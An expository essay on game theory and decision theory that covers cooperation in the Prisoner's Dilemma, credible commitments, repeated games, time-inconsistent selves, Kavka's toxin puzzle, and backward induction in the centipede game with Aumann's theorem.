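# Cooperation and credibility among agents that model their own decisions

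## Games, commitment and the circularity of predicting oneself

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. In the usual treatment, a player works out what the others will do and picks her best reply, without having to predict her own decision. But someone who makes a plan for next year has to ask whether she will still want to carry it out when the time comes, and a program that plays against a copy of itself can learn about the copy by examining its own workings.

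The formal results on agents that model their own decisions concern when they can cooperate, and when they can make plans, promises or threats that others have reason to believe. Both questions arise even in a game with two players and two moves.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Row and Column simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

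| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. In the story that goes with the game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits to the mathematician Albert Tucker, a prosecutor separates two prisoners and offers each a better deal for confessing, whatever the other does. The same difficulty arises whenever the players' goals rank the four outcomes in this order, even if those goals are unselfish.

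If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it is better against every move the other player might make. Row needs to know only her own payoffs to conclude this, and needs no opinion about Column's character or intelligence. The same holds for Column.

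A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. A strictly dominated strategy can never be part of one, because its user would always gain by switching. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium here. Randomising does not help, since a player who cooperates with probability p gets p less on average than she would by defecting. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 instead of 1.

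Talking beforehand doesn't change the outcome either. If Row believes Column's promise to cooperate, she can get 3 by breaking her own promise. If she doesn't believe it, she defects to avoid getting 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls such unenforceable promises "cheap talk".

### Commitments and credible plans

The promise still fails if the players move in turn. Suppose Row goes first, and Column, who sees her move, has promised to copy it. If Row cooperates, Column gets 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so Column breaks it. Row can foresee this, so she defects at the start, and each gets 1. David Hume described the same problem between two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither helps the other, because the one who receives help first will have no reason to return it.

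Column's promise fails because it is not credible. A plan, promise or threat is credible when its maker would have reason to carry it out once the time came. One of two remedies is a commitment, a choice that can no longer be changed. Column could, for example, hand the second move to a machine that copies Row. Row would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she would cooperate. Column gains by giving up the choice, getting 2 instead of 1. The textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment* requires a commitment to be observable and irreversible. In this example, Row would have no reason to cooperate if she could not see the machine, and Column would switch it off after she moved if that were possible.

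The other remedy leaves Column free to choose but changes her incentives. Suppose that breaking the promise would damage her reputation enough to lower her payoff by more than 1. Defecting against a cooperator would then give her less than 2, so she would choose to keep her word. The lecture outline *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* lists devices of both kinds, including burning bridges, delegating the decision and changing the payoffs through "audience costs".

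A strategy in the technical sense is a complete list of instructions, with an action for every situation in which a player might have to move, including situations that will never arise if everyone follows their instructions. Column is not bound to copy Row just because Column's list says "copy Row".

### Repeating the game

Repetition can make cooperation credible without outside enforcement. In a repeated game, the players meet round after round, each seeing everything done so far, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 shrinks the value of each later round. At the start, a stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … is worth u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …. The formula is the same whether δ represents impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round.

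Now suppose both players follow a grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once, and from then on the best she can do against permanent defection is 1 a round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

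Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.33 and defecting 3.67, so the threat is too weak. LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games* derive the threshold from these payoffs. John Nash described the grim trigger in his comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report, and noted that it is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game.

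The wording of the trigger matters. Suppose each player watches only the other's record, and Row defects once, in the first round, while Column cooperates. Column will then defect forever. Row has seen only cooperation from Column, so her strategy requires her to cooperate in the second round, but she would ignore it because cooperating would get her 0 and defecting would get her 1. The pair of strategies is still a Nash equilibrium, because nobody defects when both players follow them, so the bad instruction never applies. The lecture slides *Repeated games* (2005) fix this by making each player respond to any defection, including her own.

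Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten defined and defended in 1975, is the stricter test that catches this fault. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. This formalizes the demand that all plans and threats be credible. The repaired trigger passes this test. After a defection, both players defect forever, which is each player's best reply to the other. Before any defection, the calculation above applies.

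With discounting, checking one departure at a time in this way is enough to rule out profitable series of departures too. Suppose a series of changed moves gains a player some amount g. Rounds far enough in the future are worth less than g/2 in total, so she can return to her original strategy from then on and still gain, with only finitely many changes left. If undoing the last change eliminates the gain, that change was profitable on its own. Otherwise, she can drop it and test the one before. This eventually finds a single profitable departure, so if none exists, no series of departures can be profitable.

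Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, does worse on this test than the grim trigger. Suppose Row and Column both play tit for tat, δ = 0.9, and Row has just defected. If Column retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and Column's payoffs of 3, 0, 3, 0, ... are worth about 15.8. If Column forgives instead, mutual cooperation resumes and is worth 20, so a Column this patient would rather not carry out the threat.

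### What repetition can and cannot settle

The grim trigger can support many outcomes besides steady cooperation. The range of those outcomes depends on each player's minmax value, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold her when she responds as well as possible. If Column defects with probability q, Row's best reply is to defect, which brings her 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Column minimizes this by defecting for certain, so Row's minmax value is 1, as is Column's. No Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than her minmax value on average, because she could always get at least that much by playing her best reply to the others' expected moves in each round.

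By the folk theorem, almost any average payoffs above this floor are possible in equilibrium. More exactly, if the players could reach a set of average payoffs by mixing the four outcomes in some proportion, and each player's average exceeds her minmax value, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs when δ is close enough to 1. (It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it.) The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses the trigger argument again. The players follow a pattern that produces the target payoffs, and any departure sets off permanent defection. A departure brings a limited, one-time gain, but the resulting loss continues for the rest of the game, so it outweighs the gain for patient players.

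The pattern can favor one player. Suppose both players cooperate for three rounds, then Row defects while Column cooperates in the fourth, and the cycle repeats. Row averages 2.25 per round and Column 1.5. At δ = 0.9, when Column is about to be exploited, she still expects about 14.2 from continuing the pattern and 10 from defecting. She is most tempted one round earlier, when she could defect before Row does, but continuing is still worth about 14.8 against 12.

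In many other games the harshest punishment also hurts those who inflict it, so the threat of it is hard to believe. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, describes the solution that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986, in which players punish for a limited time and then reward those who carried out the punishment. It works if the payoffs make it possible to reward one player without rewarding the rest. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need this solution, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round and already holds both players to their minmax values. James Friedman's simpler theorem of 1971, which relies on a return to such an equilibrium, therefore covers the game completely.

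The theorem permits many equilibria, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to secure cooperation. Permanent defection is still one of them, alongside the fair and unfair patterns, and the theorem doesn't determine which one players should expect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) also object, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, that some games happen only once, and give nuclear war as an example. The trigger also relies on players seeing past moves correctly, because one misread move would end cooperation for good.

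### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Without repetition, the obvious possible source of cooperation is what the players know about each other. The dominance argument compares Row's two moves while holding Column's fixed. If Column can see what Row intends and makes the same move, Column's move is no longer fixed, and Row is in effect choosing between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. But if Row can also see what Column intends, what Row should do depends on what Column will do. That depends on what Column predicts Row will do, which Row has not yet decided.

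When each player's move depends on the other's, more than one pair of moves can be consistent with their rules, or none can. If each player adopts the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, which give no way to choose between them. If Row copies Column while Column does the opposite of Row, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If two programs each begin by running the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes. Programs that rely on proofs about each other also face a circularity. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Against a copy of itself, this program will defect only if it first proves that it will defect.

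Nigel Howard, an early student of such conditional strategies, avoided the circularity by placing the players at different levels. One player chooses a rule for responding to the other's moves, the other chooses a rule for responding to those rules, and so on. By the third level, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that this settles much. The players would still have to agree on who occupies which level, and the credibility problem would remain, since Column has little reason to expect Row to act on a visible intention if Row would gain by ignoring it. The same entry suggests that transparent agents would do better with irrevocable "action protocols", which are commitments in the sense used above.

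Circularity can also arise with a single agent, if its choice depends on a prediction of that choice. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell imagines a machine that forecasts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a contrary man named Bob. If Bob hears that he will do something with a probability of 50% or more, he refrains; if he hears a lower figure, he does it. No forecast shown to Bob can therefore be right. Askell compares the case to the halting problem, the proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The argument assumes Bob is deterministic, since a forecast of 50% would be correct if he tossed a fair coin on hearing it. The argument also applies if Bob forecasts his own actions, though one might reply that he cannot help knowing what he is about to do, and so never gets the chance to act against his forecast.

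Philosophers have also asked whether a person can assign any probability to an act she is still deciding on. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say she cannot. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, gives their argument from betting, which the Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate. If Row is offered a bet that costs 1 and returns 3 if she cooperates, taking the bet and cooperating leaves her 1 better off than defecting without it, whatever Column does. She therefore accepts, however unlikely her cooperation seemed before the offer, so we cannot infer from her acceptance how likely she thought it. James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), answers that this result reflects a faulty account of how to measure belief, and Alan Hájek rejects the betting argument and several others in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016).

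Joyce seems to have the stronger argument about measurement, since a bet that changes the act is a poor way to find out what someone believed about the act. He also argues that beliefs about one's own acts do no harm. The expected value of cooperating is 2 times the probability that Column cooperates if Row does, plus 0 times the probability that Column defects, and Row's own probability of cooperating does not appear in the sum. Askell replies that it does appear for someone like Bob, who enjoys defying forecasts. It can also appear for less eccentric players if the others respond to the same forecast.

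A theory of agents that model their own decisions must specify the self-model an agent uses to work out its decisions and explain how that model stays consistent with the decision it helps to produce. An agent may treat its later selves as separate players and adopt only plans that they would carry out. It may have source code that other programs read before they act. It may search for a proof of what another program will do, while that program may be searching for one about it. It may simulate the other player, with some way to stop the two simulations from running each other forever. Or it may hold a probability distribution over its own future actions and everything else in its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on this kind of self-prediction.

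## Plans that one's later selves will carry out

Like Column's promise to Row, a resolution can fail because the person who made it has no reason to keep it when the time comes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a consumer who chooses the best spending plan for her whole future but remains free to reconsider it. He showed that she will generally abandon the plan, even if her means and wants turn out as she expected.

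The trouble comes from how she discounts. Strotz distinguished a pleasure's calendar date from its distance from the present. If a man looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, the date has the same weight in his plans all year. If he cares less about the champagne because it is far off, its weight grows as the day approaches.

Let λ(n) be the weight an agent gives to something n years away. In 1956 she compares 1957 with 1958 using the weights λ(1) and λ(2). A year later she compares the same two years using λ(0) and λ(1). She is sure to keep the same division of spending between them only if λ(2)/λ(1) equals λ(1)/λ(0). By the same argument for later years, every such ratio must equal some constant k, so λ(n) = kⁿ. This is the exponential discounting that δ represented in the repeated game. With any other weights that depend only on distance in time, there are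 plans the agent will want to change.

Psychologists have concluded from experiments, first on animals and then on people, that weights fall steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Laibson reviewed this work in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) and took it as good evidence of inconsistent preferences, though the economist Ariel Rubinstein has since contested it. His own model uses the simpler weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …, with β between 0 and 1, which Laibson called quasi-hyperbolic. They come from Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), where the players are successive generations rather than one person's later selves. The factor β applies once to everything after the present, so the day after tomorrow counts δ times as much as tomorrow when seen from today, but only βδ times as much when seen from tomorrow.

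### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

Suppose β = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, and that each day an agent either works or lapses. Working costs that day's self 1 and gives the next day's self 2. A day's work is worth −1 + ½ × 0.9 × 2 = −0.1 to the self who does it, so on its own it isn't worth doing. But today's self values work by tomorrow's self at ½ × (−0.9 + 0.81 × 2) = 0.36. She therefore wants tomorrow's self to work, even though tomorrow's self will also value that work at −0.1 and won't want to do it.

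If every self works from today on, each later day brings 2 from the previous day's work and costs 1, a net gain of 1. The plan is therefore worth −1 + ½ × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1 + ½ × 9 = 3.5 today. If today's self lapses and the others work, she avoids the cost, but tomorrow's self works without receiving any benefit from the day before. Lapsing is therefore worth ½ × (−0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 3.6. The table excludes the benefit of yesterday's work because today's choice can't affect it.

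| | Later selves always work | Later selves never work |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's self works** | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| **Today's self lapses** | 3.6 | 0 |

The four values rank in the same order as Row's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with today's self as Row and all the later selves as Column.

A naive agent assumes that her later selves will follow whatever plan she likes best now. She plans to lapse today and work from tomorrow, and expects a payoff of 3.6. She makes the same plan each day, so she never works and gets 0.

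A committed agent makes the same plan but takes the choice away from her later selves, so she actually gets 3.6. Strotz thought such arrangements were common. He had his university pay his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest, and he mentioned the Christmas Club, a low-return savings account that people join to make themselves save. He thought people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about the future, and so are also willing to give something up to keep their options open.

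Laibson pointed to illiquid assets, such as pensions and houses, which today's self can't easily turn into cash. They made up over two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994. This is weak evidence of a demand for commitment, because people also buy houses to live in and pensions have tax advantages. Laibson's model excludes a more direct device, a contract that forces tomorrow's self to save. Tomorrow's self would renegotiate it, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty larger than the other party's loss.

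A sophisticated agent has no such device but predicts her later selves correctly. Strotz described her problem as finding the best plan among those she will actually follow. Prediction alone may not determine what she should do. In an example from Asheim (2007), *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, doing a task lowers the agent's utility by 1 immediately and raises it by 5 a period later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8. Doing it now is worth 1, doing it next period 1.2, and doing it in two periods 0.96. She might do it now because she expects that otherwise she would put it off for exactly two periods. Or she might follow the same rule in every period, doing the task with probability 1/2, which makes waiting worth 1 as well. Asheim interprets this probability as her uncertainty about what she will do, so she needn't choose at random.

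Asheim also models a partly naive agent, who assigns probability p to her present preferences lasting into the next period, where p = 0 is full sophistication and p = 1 is full naivety. In his example, she becomes less likely to do the task as p rises, and she postpones it forever once p reaches 1/2. Each time her preferences change, she can attribute the change to bad luck, so she need not learn from experience that her belief is wrong.

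### An equilibrium among selves

In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated each period's decision-maker as a separate player and looked for Nash equilibria of the resulting game. Laibson followed this approach but required subgame perfection. An agent who lives for T periods becomes T players, each controlling one period's choice. Their strategies form an equilibrium among selves if, after every history, the self whose turn it is can't gain by changing her own action while the later selves keep to their strategies.

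In an ordinary repeated game, discounting justifies checking departures one at a time as a shortcut. Here that check is the whole test, because no self controls more than one period. Today's self might well gain if she and all her later selves departed from the plan together, but under the definition she cannot make them do so.

In the work example, never working is an equilibrium, because a self who worked alone would get −0.1 instead of 0. Always working, whatever has happened before, is not an equilibrium, because each self would rather lapse and get 3.6 instead of 3.5. But the selves can use a grim trigger, under which they work as long as nobody has lapsed and never work again after a lapse. A self then gets 3.5 by working and 0 by lapsing. After a lapse, no self wants to work, given that the others won't. The plan therefore passes the same credibility test that the trigger passed between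 two players.

### Can an agent punish herself?

Many economists still doubt that this threat is credible. Suppose yesterday's self lapsed. Carrying out the punishment would leave today's self 3.5 worse off, and yesterday's self is no longer there to suffer, so today's self could call the lapse an exception and start again. If today's self can do that, yesterday's self could have predicted it, and lapsing was worth 3.6 to her. Every self can reason this way, so the plan fails.

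This argument doesn't affect whether a plan is subgame perfect, because today's self can't restore the plan by her own action alone. Whether that is a good reason depends on how literally one treats the selves as separate players. A single person can abandon a punishment by changing her mind, without the discussion and agreement that two players would need to abandon a mutual one.

Narayana Kocherlakota took the second view in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) restates his two-stage definition. A strategy for the whole series of selves is weakly reconsideration-proof if it is subgame-perfect and gives the self about to move the same value after every history. If the values differed, an agent facing the lower one would switch to the continuation with the higher one. Such a strategy is strongly reconsideration-proof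 if no other weakly reconsideration-proof strategy has a higher value.

The grim trigger fails at the first stage, because it is worth 3.5 before a lapse and 0 after one. To find out what passes, let x be the amount of work today and x′ the amount tomorrow, with 1 for a full day. The value of any plan in the example then satisfies

value today = 0.1 × (4.5x′ − x) + 0.9 × value tomorrow.

For instance, lapsing today and working ever after gives 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.6, as before. For the value to be the same number V every day, 4.5x′ − x must equal V every day. When work is all or nothing and the selves don't randomise, only constant work (V = 3.5) and constant idleness (V = 0) satisfy this condition. Constant work after every history isn't an equilibrium, so only idleness remains, and Kocherlakota's test seems to show that this agent can't control herself.

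The result changes if she can work for part of a day, with costs and benefits in proportion. (Nozawa's statement of the theory assumes a continuous range of actions.) The value now stays at 3.5 as long as x′ = (3.5 + x)/4.5. After a full day this rule requires another full day. After a day off it requires about 0.78 of a day, then 0.95, then 0.99, and so on back towards full work. Consider the following plan:

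- Every self works a full day as long as nobody has departed from the plan.
- If any self departs, the next one takes the day off, and those after her work 0.78 of a day, then 0.95, and so on.
- A departure during the recovery starts the recovery again with another day off.

The self about to move can expect 3.5 after every history, including one with a lapse. A self who departs from the plan can expect at most 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15, so no self wants to depart. No other plan with a constant value can do better. If that value, V, were greater than 3.5, x′ would have to exceed x by at least (V − 3.5)/4.5 every day, and the agent would soon have to work more than a full day. Full work is therefore strongly reconsideration-proof.

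This punishment is credible because the self who carries it out is no worse off for doing so. Her day off makes up for the slightly weaker work that follows, and the self who lapsed bears the loss. So the objection to self-punishment works against the grim trigger but doesn't rule out self-control in general.

Kocherlakota's requirement of equal values suits problems that look the same every day, but it fits less well when something such as savings carries over from one day to the next, since a richer self can expect more. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, instead compares plans by dominance. One plan dominates another if the agent does at least as well under it at every point where she might have to decide, and better at one or more. He treats a person revising her plan as the counterpart of a group that renegotiates a punishment harmful to all its members.

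An agent has little reason to switch to a better plan if she will only abandon that one too. A revision should therefore count only if the new plan is safe from revision. This definition is circular, so Asheim uses Joseph Greenberg's "theory of social situations", which classifies all the plans at once. *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* (Frug and Gavan, 2025) states the two conditions for equilibria, allowing for private information. First, a revision-proof equilibrium leads only to revision-proof equilibria, and no other revision-proof equilibrium dominates it at any point. Second, an equilibrium that isn't revision-proof leads, at some point, to a situation in which a revision-proof one dominates it.

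There may be no classification that satisfies both conditions. In the work example, let plan A be full work with the recovery rule above, and let plan B be "take today off, then follow plan A from tomorrow". Strotz noticed that many resolutions begin "I resolve, starting next". Plan B gives today's self 3.6 and every later self 3.5, so it dominates plan A. Suppose the agent has only these two plans to classify each day. If A is revision-proof on some day, it is also revision-proof on every later day, because it leads only to itself. B then can't be revision-proof on any of those days, because it would rule out A. But no revision-proof plan dominates B or the plan A that follows it, so B must be revision-proof, which is a contradiction. If instead A is never revision-proof, then B must be revision-proof on some day, because A has to be dominated by a revision-proof plan. But B leads to A,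 which is not revision-proof, so B can't be revision-proof either, which is again a contradiction.

With more plans to choose from, the agent might avoid this problem, but Frug and Gavan found a full game in which the players can't. One player gradually learns about the state of the world and reports to another, who acts on the reports. The infinite version of the game has no consistent classification, although every finite version has one.

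Even where the definition works, it may exclude less than one would expect. *Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) treats the players as a dynasty and requires a strategy to withstand joint departures by several of them. A path fails if it can be sustained only by threatening a return to something worse than an available alternative. But in a large class of games, carefully choosing what happens after a departure makes many subgame-perfect paths revision-proof, and sometimes all of them. The recovery rule in the work example is a similar choice.

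Douglas Bernheim, Debraj Ray and Şevin Yeltekin use no such refinement in *Poverty and Self-Control* (2015). They model a person with quasi-hyperbolic preferences who saves and can borrow only up to a limit, and they treat her "personal rules" as subgame-perfect equilibria among her selves. If she is neither very patient nor very impatient, there is a level of wealth above which some rule lets her accumulate without limit, and a lower level below which no rule can stop her from running down all her liquid savings. The harshest credible punishment in the model is a spending binge followed by a return to discipline. This partly answers the critics, since a self who is told to binge has little reason to object. In the model, the poor person has the same preferences as the rich one and lacks self-control because she has too little to lose from a lapse. A refinement would put this explanation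 at risk.

The term "personal rules" comes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who thinks quasi-hyperbolic weights can't adequately explain self-control. In his account, a person predicts her future behaviour from what she does now, and adjusts what she does now to that prediction. Under a true hyperbola, distant rewards keep a relatively high weight, enough to make such predictions matter. In the work example, a self who expects one lapse to lead to endless lapses loses 3.5 by lapsing, even if no later self is willing to carry out a threat to punish her. The theory does require that she can't easily persuade herself that this time is an exception. Ainslie also accepts the drawback that one can no longer deduce a unique choice from a person's incentives.

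### The toxin puzzle

In the examples so far, the agent's preferences change from day to day, but in 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a case in which they stay the same and the plan still fails. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. You may not arrange outside incentives, hire someone to force you or have yourself hypnotised.

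Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. Yet the following argument concludes that a rational agent can't collect.

1. She gets the money only if she intends at midnight to drink the toxin.
2. She can't intend to drink it if she is certain that she won't.
3. In the afternoon she will be free to reconsider, and drinking will then bring her illness and nothing else.
4. A rational agent who reconsiders takes the best option still open to her.
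5. She is rational, and at midnight she knows all of this.

At midnight she is therefore certain she won't drink, so she can't form the intention, and she gets nothing. Kavka concluded that people can't intend to do something just because the intention would pay. Their intentions depend on their reasons for the act itself, and the million dollars is a reason only for having the intention.

The premise that she will be free to reconsider holds because the offer forbids every commitment device. The premise about her self-knowledge also matters, because an agent who did not foresee how things would look in the afternoon could sincerely intend to drink, collect the money and then not drink. She would end up a million dollars richer than the sophisticated agent, who loses the money because her self-model is accurate.

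Edward McClennen rejects the fourth premise. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he describes a resolute chooser, who picks the best plan as a whole and then carries it out because it is the plan she chose. She gives up a principle he calls separability, which requires an agent to judge her options at each point as if her life began there. A sophisticated agent keeps separability and settles for the best plan it allows, which is worse than the resolute agent's plan. The resolute agent drinks the toxin and ends up ill with a million dollars, while the sophisticated agent ends up healthy with nothing. McClennen regards this as cooperation between an earlier and a later self that leaves both better off, since the self who drinks is also rich. In the work example, resolute selves would work without the need for punishments and get 3.5 each.

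Critics answer that by the afternoon the resolute agent already has the money but has not yet drunk the toxin. If she cannot reconsider, she has a commitment device, and her case doesn't show what it is rational to do when one is free. If she can reconsider, she will see that drinking gains her nothing. Resolute people end up richer, which gives everyone a reason to become resolute if they can, but it doesn't follow that a resolute person has a reason to drink once she has the money. The same objection applies to Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who keeps agreements that she would gain by breaking.

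McClennen's defenders can respond that his critics assume separability, the principle that only what lies ahead can count as a reason, when that principle is what is in dispute. The defenders are right that restating the principle doesn't refute McClennen. Game theorists who use subgame perfection have sided with the critics from the start, because it requires strategies to be an equilibrium in every subgame, whatever came before, and so assumes separability.

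Michael Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), takes a position between the two. He asks whether the agent would later regret having given up her plan. Someone who stays in bed instead of working may well regret it that evening, which gives her some reason not to reopen the question in the morning, whereas someone who decides not to drink the toxin will be glad she did. This test supports sticking to a plan despite temptation, but it doesn't require anyone to drink the toxin. It helps less with a plan to start tomorrow, because the agent can intend to have no regrets from then on.

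Resolute choice also leaves open which plan the agent should be resolute about. On the first day of the work example, the best plan is to lapse at once and work from then on, but on the second day the best plan is to lapse that day. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn, each taking over when the one before him dies. He could find no reason to give one brother's wishes more authority than another's. A resolute agent needs such a reason, because without one she may adopt a new plan each day.

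Kavka's billionaire makes his offer only once, so failing to carry out the intention has no later consequences. If he repeated the offer every day and withdrew it for good the first time the agent failed to drink, she would have an ordinary reason to drink each day, which is to keep the chance of another million the next day. This works only if she never knows that a particular day is the last. If she knew, she would have no reason to drink on that day, so she couldn't form the intention and collect the money. She would then gain nothing by drinking the day before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier day, back to the first.

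## Games with a known last round

The billionaire's daily offer fails if the agent knows which day is the last, and the same reasoning seems to rule out cooperation between two players. Suppose Row and Column know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Each wants the largest total payoff and does not discount later rounds.

In round 10, neither player can reward or punish the other later, so both defect, whatever has happened before. In round 9, Row would have a reason to cooperate only if Column would treat her better in round 10 for it. Column will defect in round 10 anyway, so Row defects and gets 1 more than she would by cooperating. Column reasons the same way. In round 8, both players foresee defection in rounds 9 and 10 whatever they do now, so they defect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1. Each player gets 10 in total, although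 each would have got 20 if both had cooperated in all ten rounds.

Backward induction solves the last choice first, then treats that answer as fixed when solving the choice before it. The grim trigger fails in a game with a known last round because the player already expects the defection it threatens. An infinitely repeated game has no last round, so backward induction cannot start.

Allowing threats that aren't credible doesn't make cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) point out that every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round, even if some strategies call for cooperation in situations that never arise. Suppose Row is the player who might cooperate in the last round where either player might. If she defected in that round and every later one, she would gain 1 immediately and still get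 at least 1 in each later round, which is all she was getting before, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, published in 1981, has the same structure, but the players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. The payoffs below come from *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022).

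| Move | Player who chooses | Row's payoff if she stops | Column's payoff if she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Column | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Row | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Column | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Row | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | Column | 4 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | – | 6 | 5 |

At move 6, Column gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so she stops. Row foresees this at move 5, where stopping gives her 5 and continuing gives her 4, so she stops too. By the same reasoning, Column would stop at move 4 (4 against 3), Row at move 3 (3 against 2), Column at move 2 (2 against 1) and Row at move 1 (1 against 0). Row therefore stops immediately, and she gets 1 and Column gets 0, when they could have had 6 and 5.

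Row's first choice depends on a prediction about her own later choice. She stops because she expects Column to stop at move 2, and Column would stop there expecting Row to stop at move 3.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann showed what the players must know about each other for this reasoning to hold. His theorem covers games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. It also assumes that a player choosing a move is never indifferent between two endings that are still possible.

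Aumann's model has a set of possible states, each specifying a strategy for every player. A player knows her own strategy but may be unable to tell some states apart, and she knows a fact if it holds in every state she can't rule out. She is rational if, at each of her moves, there is no other strategy that she knows would give her more from that point on. This must hold even at moves she knows the game will never reach. The definition is undemanding in one respect, since she only has to avoid choices she knows are worse, not maximise expected value.

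Rationality is common knowledge if everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if this holds at the start of the game, every player's strategy is the one that backward induction gives. The proof starts at the end of the game:

1. At move 6 of the centipede game, Column knows that stopping gives her more. If her strategy were to continue, she would be irrational, so her strategy is to stop.
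2. Row knows that rationality is common knowledge, so she can work out step 1 for herself. She therefore knows that stopping at move 5 would give her 5 and continuing would give her 4. Since she is rational, her strategy is to stop.
3. Column knows everything in step 2, and so on back to move 1.

The theorem does not cover the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players move simultaneously. The same induction still works, because defecting in the last round is better whichever move the other player makes.

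### Beliefs about a player who should have stopped

The proof relies on what Column would do at move 2. But if rationality is common knowledge, Row stops at move 1 and Column never gets to choose. If she does get to choose, something she thought she knew was false. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny concluded that the argument undermines itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains that a few levels of knowledge are enough to make Row stop in a short centipede game. If Column also knows everything that Row knows, she can work out that Row will stop, so she has to give up some of this knowledge if Row continues.

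In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Ken Binmore argues that a player who departs from rational play has given evidence of irrationality, and that the others would be foolish to ignore it. Suppose that after Row continues, Column thinks Row will continue again at move 3 with probability p. If Column plans to continue now and stop at move 4, her expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. If p is above 1/3, this is more than the 2 she gets by stopping at once. If Row can foresee that Column will continue, Row should continue at move 1, since she can then stop at move 3 and get 3 instead of 1.

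Binmore also defends a Nash equilibrium in which Row stops at once, but Column would have continued with probability 1/3. In the six-move game, if Row continued and then stopped at move 3, her expected payoff would be 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as she gets by stopping at once. Continuing would therefore have been equally rational.

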